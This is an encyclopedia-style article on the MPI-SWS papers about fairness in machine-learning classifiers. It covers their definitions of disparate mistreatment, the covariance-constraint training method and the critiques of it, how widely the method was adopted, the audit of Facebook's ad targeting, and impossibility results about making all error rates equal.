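# Influence and criticism of MPI-SWS research on algorithmic fairness

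## The MPI-SWS papers, their definitions of fairness and their citation record

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail, disadvantage some social groups, and how to build systems that do not. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS), a German research institute with sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern, was an early centre of this work. Between 2015 and 2019, Krishna Gummadi, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez, Isabel Valera, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Nina Grgić-Hlača published a series of papers there, several with outside co-authors such as Adrian Weller of the University of Cambridge. They proposed mathematical definitions of a fair decision, developed training methods to satisfy them, and asked members of the public which decision processes they considered fair.

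The community that took up these questions grew around the FAT-ML workshops and then the FAT* conference (for fairness, accountability and transparency), which first met in New York in February 2018 and is now called ACM FAccT. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that 69% dealt with fairness. About 30% came from the humanities, social sciences and arts, a large share for a computing conference.

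The main MPI-SWS papers, in order:

- 2017, AISTATS (machine learning and statistics): Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, trained classifiers under a limit on the covariance between group membership and the decision. A preprint had circulated since 2015.
- April 2017, WWW (the web conference): Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, defined disparate mistreatment.
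- December 2017, NeurIPS (machine learning): Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, asked which decisions each group would prefer for itself.
- February 2018, AAAI (artificial intelligence): Grgić-Hlača, Zafar, Gummadi and Weller, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, turned to the inputs of a decision.
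- February 2018, FAT*: Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, audited Facebook's tools for advertisers.
- April 2018, WWW: Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles, Gummadi and Weller, in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed lay people about criminal risk prediction.
- August 2018, KDD (data mining): Speicher and co-authors applied an inequality index from economics to classifiers.
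- 2019, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*: the long version of the covariance work.

Only one of the eight papers appeared at FAT*, which did not yet exist when the 2017 papers were published. The disparate mistreatment paper appeared at the FAT-ML workshop in November 2016 and earned a best-paper honourable mention at WWW, according to MPI-SWS's publication page, *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. Gummadi has since moved towards other subjects, and all three 2026 papers listed in ML Anthology's bibliographic index, *Gummadi, Krishna P*, concern large language models.

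### Three definitions and six pedestrians

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Here there are two, positive and negative. The classifier takes a list of a person's features, x, and returns a prediction, ŷ. Developers train it on past cases whose true class, y, they know. A sensitive attribute, z, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not discriminate. A false positive is a person the classifier wrongly puts in the positive class, and a false negative is a person it wrongly puts in the negative class. "Positive" does not imply anything good, since in a bail system the positive class may be the people who will commit another crime.

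Zafar and colleagues explained their definitions with an invented case in which police use software to choose which pedestrians to stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. The software can use two non-sensitive features, a bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. The sensitive attribute is gender. Three classifiers each decide whether to stop the same six people.

| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Has weapon | C1 | C2 | C3 |
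|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | pass |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | pass | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | pass | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | pass | stop | pass |

Disparate treatment means that the decision changes when only the sensitive attribute changes. A classifier avoids it if P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), so that someone's gender, for example, does not affect the prediction once the other features are known. Man 1 and Woman 1 have identical features apart from gender, but classifier C2 stops him and lets her pass. C3 stops Woman 2 and lets Man 2 pass, although they too differ only in gender. C1 makes the same decision for the man and the woman in each pair.

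Disparate impact means that the groups receive the decision at different rates. To avoid it, a classifier needs P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1). C1 fails because it stops every man but only two of the three women.

The new notion, disparate mistreatment, compares mistakes. The false positive rate is the share of unarmed people whom the classifier stops, and the false negative rate is the share of armed people whom it lets pass. Counting through the six cases gives these figures, men first:

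| | Stop rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 100% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 33% / 67% |
| C2 | 67% / 67% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 67% |
| C3 | 67% / 67% | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% | 67% / 67% |

Only C3 is free of disparate mistreatment, but it is also the least accurate of the three, misclassifying four people out of six. C2 has the widest gap in error rates between men and women but misclassifies only two. Because error rates can be equal and still high, the MPI-SWS method minimises the ordinary training loss subject to a fairness constraint.

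None of the three classifiers passes every test. A perfectly accurate classifier would not pass them all either, since it would have to stop Man 2 and let Woman 2 pass although their features other than gender are the same. A fourth rule, which is not in the original figure, passes every test by stopping only people who show both signs. It stops one armed man and one armed woman, misses one armed person in each group and does not use gender. This is possible partly because two of the three people in each group carry weapons. When such base rates differ between groups, impossibility results show that no useful classifier can equalize every error measure at once.

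"Disparate mistreatment" covers a family of conditions. Besides the overall error rate and the two rates above, Zafar and colleagues listed the false discovery rate (the share of positive predictions that are wrong) and the false omission rate (the share of negative predictions that are wrong). For false positives, the condition is P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = −1) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = −1). The choice of measure depends on whom a mistake hurts. They suggested equal false positive rates for pretrial detention, where jailing the innocent is the graver error, and equal false negative rates for loans, where the harm falls on creditworthy people whom the lender turns down. Their training method covered the overall error rate and the false positive and false negative rates, but they left the other two measures to future work because those are computationally harder.

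The argument for the new definition assumes that the correct decisions are known. Zafar and colleagues preferred disparate impact, which needs no ground truth, when the only data are past decisions that prejudiced people may have made. They thought disparate impact was misleading when the truth is on record, since it can force equal outcomes on groups that differ in qualification, and they cited the 2009 US Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* as a warning. The two situations are harder to separate than this suggests, and they used lending as an example of both. Stop-and-search is also hard to classify, because police learn whether someone had a weapon only by searching them. Real records therefore show how many stops found no weapon, but not how many armed people were never stopped. Such records give a false discovery rate, one of the two measures the method could not handle.

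### The same idea under another name

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro published an equivalent definition, equalized odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* at NeurIPS in December 2016. It requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged the equivalence and described the two projects as concurrent. Strictly, equalized odds corresponds to one member of their family of definitions, the one that equalizes both rates.

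The methods differed more than the definitions did. Hardt and his co-authors took a finished classifier and gave each group its own cut-off score, which requires knowing each person's group at decision time. Zafar and colleagues applied the fairness condition during training, so the finished classifier could make decisions without that information. They considered this an advantage where privacy rules or disparate treatment law prevent decisions from using the sensitive attribute.

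Later work mostly uses the term "equalized odds", though the strongest citation evidence for this is indirect. Laufer and colleagues built a network of FAccT papers, the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, and used an algorithm to divide it into clusters of papers that cite one another heavily. In the cluster on fairness and machine learning, the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro was the most cited.

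### What the citation counts can tell

Laufer and colleagues named the top article in each of the ten largest clusters, and none of these is an MPI-SWS paper. This is weak evidence of neglect, because even a paper ranked second in its cluster would have been left out, and their main data source ended with the 2020 conference.

Citation totals are hardly more reliable, because each index counts differently. Crossref, where most academic publishers register their articles, counts only the references that publishers deposit, and it misses work without a DOI, the permanent identifier it uses to count citations. The *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, which carries AISTATS, ICML and the first FAT* conference, does not assign DOIs. Crossref therefore misses much of the machine-learning literature that would cite these papers, and it has no count for the AISTATS paper on covariance constraints.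 It also has none for the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which would be the most useful comparison. Google Scholar's totals are higher because it also indexes preprints, theses and reports. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex build their own citation graphs and have their own rules for merging preprints with published versions, so their totals differ from Google Scholar's and from each other's. These rules affect the count for the covariance work, which exists as a 2015 preprint, a 2017 conference paper and a 2019 journal article.

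Each citing paper also adds one to the citation count, whether it trains a classifier with the MPI-SWS code or cites "Zafar et al." in a bracket with six other definitions of fairness.

### The Facebook audit

The group's direct contribution to FAT* 2018 concerned advertising. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude Facebook users from housing ads by "ethnic affinity", a label that Facebook inferred from people's interests. Facebook then barred the use of the label in ads for housing, jobs and financial services. Speicher and eight colleagues from MPI-SWS, Northeastern University and institutions in France and Brazil tested whether such a ban could work.

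They defined a discriminatory ad by the people it targets. Intent is hard to observe, and careless advertisers can do harm without it. A rule about process, such as a list of forbidden attributes, fails when advertisers can target the same audience in other ways. Their measure divides the share of relevant users in a sensitive group whom the advertiser selects by the share selected among all other relevant users. If an advertiser picks 40% of the relevant women and 50% of the relevant men, the ratio is 0.8. Disparity is the larger of this ratio and its inverse, which here is 1.25. They proposed 1.25 as the threshold, following the 80% rule in US employment guidance. This definition applies disparate impact to advertising. Gummadi also co-authored *Beyond Distributive Fairness*, which came out the same month and defended judging a decision by its inputs, the approach rejected for ads in the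 audit.

The tests covered Facebook's three ways of choosing an audience.

The first targeting method lets an advertiser upload a list of names and contact details to Facebook without sending any forbidden attribute. Speicher and colleagues downloaded 7.5 million public voter records from North Carolina and uploaded random samples of 10,000 voters who shared one attribute. Facebook could target between 57% and 71% of each list. It estimated that 91.4% of the users it matched from the list of women were women, and that 82.5% of those from the list of Black voters had the matching ethnic affinity. The method did worse for Asian voters, at 28.8%, though they made up only 1% of the voter file.

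The second route is targeting by attribute. Facebook offered more than 1,100 standard attributes, and several worked almost as well as the banned label. Users with African American affinity were 7.06 times as common among Black voters as among others, compared with 6.44 times for users whom Facebook classed as very liberal. Advertisers could also type in free-form interests, of which the team collected nearly 240,000. People with African American affinity made up 89% of the audience for "BlackNews.com", against 16% of US users. The team also used Facebook's own suggestion tool to find more skewed audiences, going in six steps from "Fox", whose audience was 37% conservative, to "The Sean Hannity Show", whose audience was 95% conservative.

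The third method was look-alike audiences, in which the advertiser supplies a source list and Facebook finds similar people. From lists of 10,000 people, Facebook built audiences of about 4.2 million in each of five bands of similarity, and the skew in the lists carried over. Of the look-alike audiences built from lists of a single ethnic group, only the closest match to the white list fell below the 1.25 threshold.

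Speicher and colleagues ran no ads. They used Facebook's estimates of audience size and, for race, had to rely on affinity labels, which are not the same as race. They showed what a malicious advertiser could do but had no evidence of how many did it. Still, the audit is hard to fault as an argument against banning attributes one by one, and it reached readers outside computer science within months. In August 2018, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, cited its table of attributes by race in comments to the US Federal Trade Commission (CDT (2018)).

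To settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to build look-alike audiences for housing, job and credit ads without using age, gender, postcode or any of several other fields. This change soon allowed the argument to be tested. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) followed up the 2018 result on look-alikes, which they called their own prior work, by comparing the old tool with the new one. From an all-female source list, the old tool delivered an ad to an audience that was 96.1% women, compared with 91.2% for the new tool.

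After an advertiser chooses a target audience, the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to study this second step in *Discrimination through optimization*. With identical targeting, their ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and their ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female. An advertiser could therefore discriminate without intending to. This was a larger finding than the 2018 one, and later auditors have mostly built on it.

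Only a few researchers connect the MPI-SWS work to later studies. Muhammad Ali and Alan Mislove worked on both the 2018 audit and the delivery study, and Mislove also worked on the look-alike comparison. Aleksandra Korolova, a co-author of the delivery study, later co-wrote *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021), which cites the 2018 paper. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) trace their method to the 2019 delivery study.

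They were evaluating a 2022 settlement in which Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed with the US Department of Justice to bring the audience that sees a housing ad closer to the audience eligible for it. Like the 2018 measure, the settlement's test is based on the people an ad reaches, although this resemblance does not prove that the settlement drew on the measure. The settlement is also more lenient. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and men get 40% of the views. Under the settlement, this is a variance of 10%, which is the looser of its two limits. If views are used as a proxy for people, the measure of Speicher and colleagues gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, well over their threshold. A variance of 5%, the stricter limit, gives 1.22, just within the threshold.

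Imana and colleagues found that Meta's system reduced variance, but that each dollar reached fewer people. Splitting the budget into a separate campaign for each group reached more people in every group for the same money. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tried a version of this on Google with a US state agency whose ads for small-business support had been going disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. Separate campaigns for men and women would have left out users with no gender label, so the new design included them directly. This design reduced the skew and cost less than finer demographic targeting.

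## Classifiers trained under covariance constraints: method, adoption and failures

Suppose a bank approves 30% of the women who apply for a loan and 50% of the men. The ratio is 60%, so the bank fails the p%-rule at the usual threshold of 80%. A developer would want the most accurate classifier that passes, but standard training methods cannot search for it directly. They adjust the classifier's weights in small steps that reduce the error. A small step usually changes no applicant's decision, so the ratio stays the same and gives no indication of which adjustments would raise it. The rule is also non-convex, so training can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but much worse than the best one.

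In their AISTATS paper, Zafar and colleagues replaced the ratio with a quantity that responds to every adjustment, the decision boundary covariance:

(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) d(x_i)

Here N is the number of people in the training data, z_i is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, and z̄ is the share of people with z = 1. The signed distance d(x_i) is positive if the classifier approves the person and negative if it does not, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary. The formula simplifies to z̄(1 − z̄) times the difference between the two groups' average signed distances, so the covariance measures a gap between averages, not how many people in each group the classifier approves.

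In logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, d(x) is the weighted sum itself, θᵀx. The training problem becomes:

minimise −Σ log p(y_i | x_i, θ)
subject to −c ≤ (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i ≤ c

The first line is the ordinary loss. The second keeps the covariance within a threshold c that the developer chooses, and a lower c generally raises the p% but lowers accuracy. The loss and the constraint are both convex, so a solver can find the global optimum. The sensitive attribute z appears only in the constraint, so the finished classifier is group-blind if the developer leaves z out of the features x.

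The same paper also turned the problem around:

minimise |(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄) θᵀx_i|
subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*)

L is the loss, θ* is the set of weights that training would find without a fairness constraint, and γ is the extra loss the developer will tolerate. This version follows the "business necessity" defence in US law, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact but should cause as little as its legitimate needs allow. Zafar and colleagues wrote that γ = 0 gives the most fairness possible without losing accuracy. For logistic regression, however, the loss normally has a single best set of weights, so γ = 0 just returns the original classifier.

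A finer variant caps the loss for each person separately. It was motivated by results on a bank marketing dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute. The ordinary constraint reached parity on that dataset by moving younger and older customers out of the positive class, without moving anyone aged 25 to 60 into it. With individual caps, the developer can guarantee that nobody already accepted is rejected. The classifier then has to move people from both groups into the positive class, and it makes more mistakes for the same p%.

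### Counting only the mistakes

In their WWW paper on disparate mistreatment, Zafar and colleagues kept the covariance but replaced d(x) with min(0, y·d(x)), where the true class y is +1 or −1. This expression is zero for a correct decision and negative for a mistake, falling further below zero the further the person lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. To equalize false positive rates, they counted only mistakes about people whose true class is negative.

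The change makes the problem non-convex. The two groups enter the sum with opposite signs, so one group's part curves upwards and the other's curves downwards. The solver handles this "convex-concave" problem with a heuristic that repeatedly replaces the non-convex part with a straight-line approximation and solves the easier problem that results. Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee a global optimum.

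Their real-world test used ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The task was to predict which of 5,278 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Always predicting "no" would be right 53% of the time. Logistic regression without constraints was right 66.8% of the time. Its false positive rate was 0.35 for black defendants and 0.17 for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 0.31 and 0.61 respectively. The table compares this with three corrections that target both error rates at once. Each gap is the rate for black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. The right-hand columns come from Zafar and colleagues' 2019 journal article, which repeated the experiment.

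| | Accuracy, 2017 | False positive gap | False negative gap | Accuracy, 2019 | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.668 | 0.18 | −0.30 | 0.664 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| Covariance constraints | 0.661 | 0.03 | −0.11 | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Simple baseline | 0.660 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.615 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Hardt, Price and Srebro | 0.645 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

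The baseline retrains the classifier with increasingly heavy penalties for errors on the worse-off group. It did about as well as the covariance method in 2017 but failed badly in 2019. The post-processing method of Hardt and his co-authors came closest to equal error rates in both years, but it lost more accuracy than any other method that worked. All these runs used race as a feature, so the COMPAS results don't show how well the methods work for group-blind classifiers, where the covariance method had its clearest advantage.

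Zafar and colleagues first attributed the gaps that remained in 2017 to a small training set of 2,639 people. In 2019 they also identified a flaw in the formula. The 2017 covariance averaged over the whole dataset, although only people who do not reoffend can be false positives. Setting it to zero therefore pushes towards equal false positives as a share of everyone in each group, which differs from equal false positive rates among non-reoffenders when base rates differ. In the COMPAS data, 48% of black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend. Even if distances from the decision boundary were a perfect proxy for error counts, the black false positive rate would be about 1.28 times the white rate, and the white false negative rate about 1.34 times the black rate.

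Both gaps that remained in 2017 are in those directions. The flaw cannot fully explain them, because the baseline doesn't use covariance and left similar gaps. The 2019 version averages only over people with the relevant true class. Its gaps are much smaller, but it was also trained on 70% of the data, while the earlier version used half.

The method works less well when one group has higher rates of both false positives and false negatives. On one such artificial dataset in the 2019 article, constraining both rates cut accuracy from 0.81 to 0.58, though it brought the groups' false positive rates close together, at 80% and 85%.

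### Who took up the method

Zafar and colleagues released their code as *fair classification*, with separate directories for disparate impact, disparate mistreatment and the later preference-based work. The clearest adoption outside the group is in scikit-lego, which extends the popular Python library scikit-learn. Its DemographicParityClassifier solves the constrained logistic regression above, and scikit-lego's *Fairness* page cites the AISTATS paper and repeats its reasons for avoiding the p%-rule. Two smaller packages, fairpy and fairensics, also implement the method.

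scikit-lego's EqualOpportunityClassifier departs from the MPI-SWS recipe. It applies the plain covariance to everyone whose true class is positive, including those the classifier gets right. That keeps the problem convex, but correct decisions now count towards the total along with mistakes.

Users of both classifiers set a covariance threshold that is hard to interpret. With two groups of equal size, a threshold of c allows their average distances to differ by 4c. If one group makes up 0.8% of the data, the same threshold allows a difference of about 126c. Zafar and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by setting each threshold as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance.

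Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit that began at Microsoft Research, came close to including the method. In March 2022 a contributor, rensoostenbach (2022), submitted a version in *ENH add mitigation algorithm "Mechanisms for Fair Classification" by Zafar et al*. The discussion that followed was about software, specifically test coverage and a new scikit-learn release that broke an import. The request was still open in September 2025. The class would have gone into a module named linear_model, which was absent from Fairlearn's *API Docs* in August 2025. The changes listed for Fairlearn's *v0.14.0*, released on 8 June 2026 according to its *Frequently asked questions*, do not include the class. In the meantime Fairlearn had added a different, older method, published by Richard Zemel and colleagues in 2013.

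Fairlearn's *Mitigations* page lists the post-processing method of Hardt, Price and Srebro and a "reductions" method that Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018. The reductions method turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training problems with reweighted data, so it works with almost any kind of model. The covariance method needs a convex classifier, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine, which probably limited its appeal to toolkit builders. Some teachers still use it, though. A 2025 course at the University of Illinois Chicago used the AISTATS paper to introduce the problem of non-convex fairness constraints, then covered the paper's limitations.

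Other researchers also found a way to constrain the false discovery rate, which the MPI-SWS group had left open. The convex-concave trick fails for this rate because both its numerator and its denominator change with the classifier. At FAT* 2019, Elisa Celis, Lingxiao Huang, Vijay Keswani and Nisheeth Vishnoi presented *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, an algorithm with provable guarantees for such ratios. It first fixes a limit on the ratio, so that the constraint can be rewritten without division. For example, "at most 20% of positive predictions are wrong" becomes "false positives minus 0.2 times all positive predictions is at most zero". The algorithm solves the problem for a range of limits and keeps the best answer. IBM's toolkit AIF360 includes it.

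### Zero covariance with unequal outcomes

In an example with two groups of four people, the signed distances from the decision boundary are +1, +1, +1 and −3 in the first group and −1, −1, −1 and +3 in the second. The distances average zero in both groups, so the covariance is zero and the constraint is fully satisfied. The classifier nevertheless accepts 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, which is a p% of 33.

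In 2017, Zafar and colleagues wrote that they had observed the link between covariance and the p%-rule only empirically. In their 2019 article, they acknowledged that equal acceptance rates imply a covariance near zero but not the reverse, and gave a counterexample. Five women sit just below the boundary and one sits far above it, while the men are split evenly between the two sides. The covariance is zero, yet the classifier accepts half the men and one woman in six. They answered that outliers spoil any learning method and that developers may want to remove them first. Removing outliers helps with a stray data point but not with a group whose scores are skewed, because the long tail consists of ordinary members.

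A positive threshold has another weakness because the constraint uses θᵀx instead of a true distance. Halving every weight halves the covariance without changing any decision. The loss discourages this because smaller weights make the predicted probabilities less confident, but the solver can still achieve part of the required reduction in covariance by shrinking the weights instead of changing decisions.

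How much this matters in practice depends on the data. In the group-blind experiments on the bank data and on Adult, a US census dataset used to predict high incomes, near-zero covariance coincided with nearly equal acceptance rates. When Zafar and colleagues gave the Adult classifier access to gender, their constraint only reduced the gap between men and women from 18 percentage points to 9. Post-processing reduced it to 1, with accuracy of 0.828 against 0.839.

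In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020), Michael Lohaus, Michaël Perrot and Ulrike von Luxburg examined several methods that replace a fairness condition with one that is easier to optimise, including both MPI-SWS constraints. They showed that a classifier can satisfy the substitute and still be very unfair. Their alternative, SearchFair, adds a fairness penalty to the loss and checks the original condition as it adjusts the penalty's weight. The classifier's measured unfairness changes continuously with this weight, so if one weight favours the first group and another favours the second, some weight in between favours neither. The algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving the interval.

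*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, by Wei Yao and colleagues (2024), attributed the problem to people far from the boundary. A person at distance 10 affects the average ten times as much as a person at distance 1, although each receives one decision. Yao and colleagues passed the distances through an S-shaped curve, which flattens the extremes and brings the total closer to a count. But the curve is not convex, and Zafar and colleagues had chosen the covariance for its convexity.

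### Hair length and the case for blindness

*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), by Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley, raised an objection that a better stand-in would not answer. It argued that a classifier that is not given group membership equalizes outcomes between groups by using whatever features reveal the group. In the paper's invented hiring example, employers care about work experience, of which the men have more, and hair length is irrelevant to the job. A classifier trained with the MPI-SWS method began to reward long hair. It therefore rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the unconstrained classifier would have rejected.

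The formula makes this almost unavoidable. With c = 0, the constraint on a linear classifier reduces to

θ_experience · Cov(z, experience) + θ_hair · Cov(z, hair) = 0

If z = 1 stands for men, z has a positive covariance with experience and a negative covariance with hair length. The classifier can give experience no weight or give hair length a positive weight.

Lipton and his co-authors also proved that group-blind methods generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes than setting a separate threshold for each group. They concluded that openly treating the groups differently is a better way to correct a disparity.

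The objection does not affect the privacy argument for blindness, since a decision-maker who lacks the sensitive attribute cannot set thresholds by group. The legal argument is more vulnerable, and the 2019 article weakens it by acknowledging in a footnote that deliberately using a correlated feature to disadvantage a group, as lenders did when they "redlined" neighbourhoods, also counts as disparate treatment in US law. The article then considers only explicit use of the attribute, on the ground that hidden disparate treatment is hard to detect. But a developer who trains with a covariance constraint deliberately includes the group in the training problem, in code that a court could read.

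Later evidence from neural networks supports this. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), Lohaus and different colleagues found that the harder they pushed a network towards equal outcomes, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from its internal state. They argued that such networks are likely to be unlawful in many US settings. Some legal scholars are less worried. Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that US law allows many uses of race in building a model, particularly to remove unfair features of an earlier design. If Kim is right, the covariance method may well be lawful because of the correction's purpose, and the classifier's blindness matters much less than Zafar and colleagues supposed.

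### How it compares with other methods

Sorelle Friedler and five colleagues ran the first broad independent comparison, *A Comparative Study of Fairness-Enhancing Interventions in Machine Learning*, at FAT* 2019. They tested both versions of the covariance classifier, one that limits unfairness and one that limits lost accuracy, against several rivals on common datasets. Their main finding was that the same method could look noticeably fairer or less fair depending on how they prepared the data and how they randomly split it into training and test sets. Differences of one or two percentage points, like several in the COMPAS table, are therefore poor grounds for ranking methods.

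In a later study, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), André Cruz and Moritz Hardt trained thousands of models to compare methods for equalizing error rates. They thought earlier comparisons were often misleading because the methods were built on different underlying models, so a method could look better only because its model was better. Earlier work also compared classifiers that met the fairness condition to different degrees. To correct for both problems, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each fairness-trained model, choosing new thresholds for each group to recover the best accuracy it could reach without the constraint. They found that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they could feasibly evaluate, at every level of fairness.

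Hardt co-invented post-processing, but the result agrees with a 2019 finding by Zafar and colleagues, who had developed a competing method. Post-processing gave the best trade-off of the methods they tried on both the Adult and bank data. However, Blake Woodworth and colleagues showed theoretically in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that correcting a finished classifier can be far from optimal, since training may have discarded information that a fair classifier would need. Cruz and Hardt's experiments suggest that this seldom matters for strong models on large tables of data.

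Post-processing requires a person's group to make each decision. The covariance method can work without it, but was less accurate that way in the 2019 article's test on New York police stops. The task was to predict whether a stopped pedestrian had a weapon, with constraints on both error rates. When both methods used race, the covariance method reached an accuracy of 0.726 and post-processing 0.722. Without race, the covariance method's accuracy fell to 0.642, and post-processing could not run.

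## Disparate mistreatment in use, and the limits of equal error rates

Anyone who has a system's predictions and the true outcomes can compare error rates, however the system was built. ProPublica did this in May 2016, months before the MPI-SWS paper appeared, using COMPAS scores and arrest records from Broward County. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had labelled 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives these figures for a sample of 7,214 people.

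Zafar and colleagues formalised this comparison and cited an earlier study of New York police stops, by Sharad Goel and two co-authors, as a precedent. Goel later co-wrote one of the main critiques of equal error rates.

### Who compares error rates, and under what name

The R package *fairness*, by Nikita Kozodoi and Tibor Varga, has separate functions for comparing false positive and false negative rates, and the MPI-SWS paper is one of its five references. Its COMPAS sample data contain 3,175 black and 2,103 white defendants, the same numbers as in the MPI-SWS experiment. The package also has an "equalized odds" function, although the paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro is not among the references. In the package's example, this function compares only sensitivity, the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Sensitivity is 0.75 for black defendants and 0.47 for white defendants,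 so the false negative rates are 0.25 and 0.53. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which a user has to compare with the false positive function.

Elsewhere, Hardt and his co-authors usually get the credit. *Fairness Auditing and Debiasing for 'mlr3'* (Pfisterer, Siyi and Lang), the manual of another R package, cites Hardt et al. for equalized odds. So does *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025), and its table of 20 fairness measures has no entry for disparate mistreatment.

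Auditors can also work directly from ProPublica's analysis. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) filtered the COMPAS data as ProPublica had and used the same cut-off, counting scores of 5 and above as positive. It then compared the full table of right and wrong predictions across sexes, races and combinations of the two. Researchers have also applied false positive rates to credit scoring and child welfare services. Comparing error rates across groups is now routine, but only a small part of this practice can be traced to the MPI-SWS paper.

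### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica with a different test. Defendants whom COMPAS labelled high-risk were later rearrested at similar rates whatever their race, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' numbers could be correct.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the share of positive predictions that are correct. As shares of the whole group, the true positives are p(1 − FNR) and the false positives are (1 − p)FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore:

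FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the MPI-SWS version of the COMPAS data, the base rates of new arrest are 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Out of 1,000 black defendants, 520 have a new arrest, and a classifier with a PPV of 0.65 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups would flag 338 of them. Since 65% of its flags are correct, it would flag 520 people in total, including 182 of the 480 with no new arrest, which is a false positive rate of 0.38. The same calculation gives 0.22 for white defendants.

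Equalizing the error rates shifts the gap to how often a high-risk label is correct. If both groups had a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.35, the label would be correct for 70% of the black defendants who receive it and 58% of the white defendants who do. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for probability scores. They required calibration within each group, which means that of the people given a score of 0.3, for example, 30% belong to the positive class. They also required the average score of people in the positive class, s₁, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of people in the negative class, s₀. Calibration makes a group's average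 score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, which gives p = s₀/(1 − s₁ + s₀). Since s₁ and s₀ are the same in both groups, the base rate must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledged both results in their 2017 paper and allowed the groups' rates to differ by up to a chosen threshold ε. The overall error rate is p·FNR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is a group's base rate, so groups with different base rates can match on all three measures their method covered only if the false positive rate equals the false negative rate.

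### How much a small tolerance buys

Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but they left open how close these approximations must be in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (FAccT 2023) that tolerating modest deviations makes the fairness criteria much easier to satisfy together.

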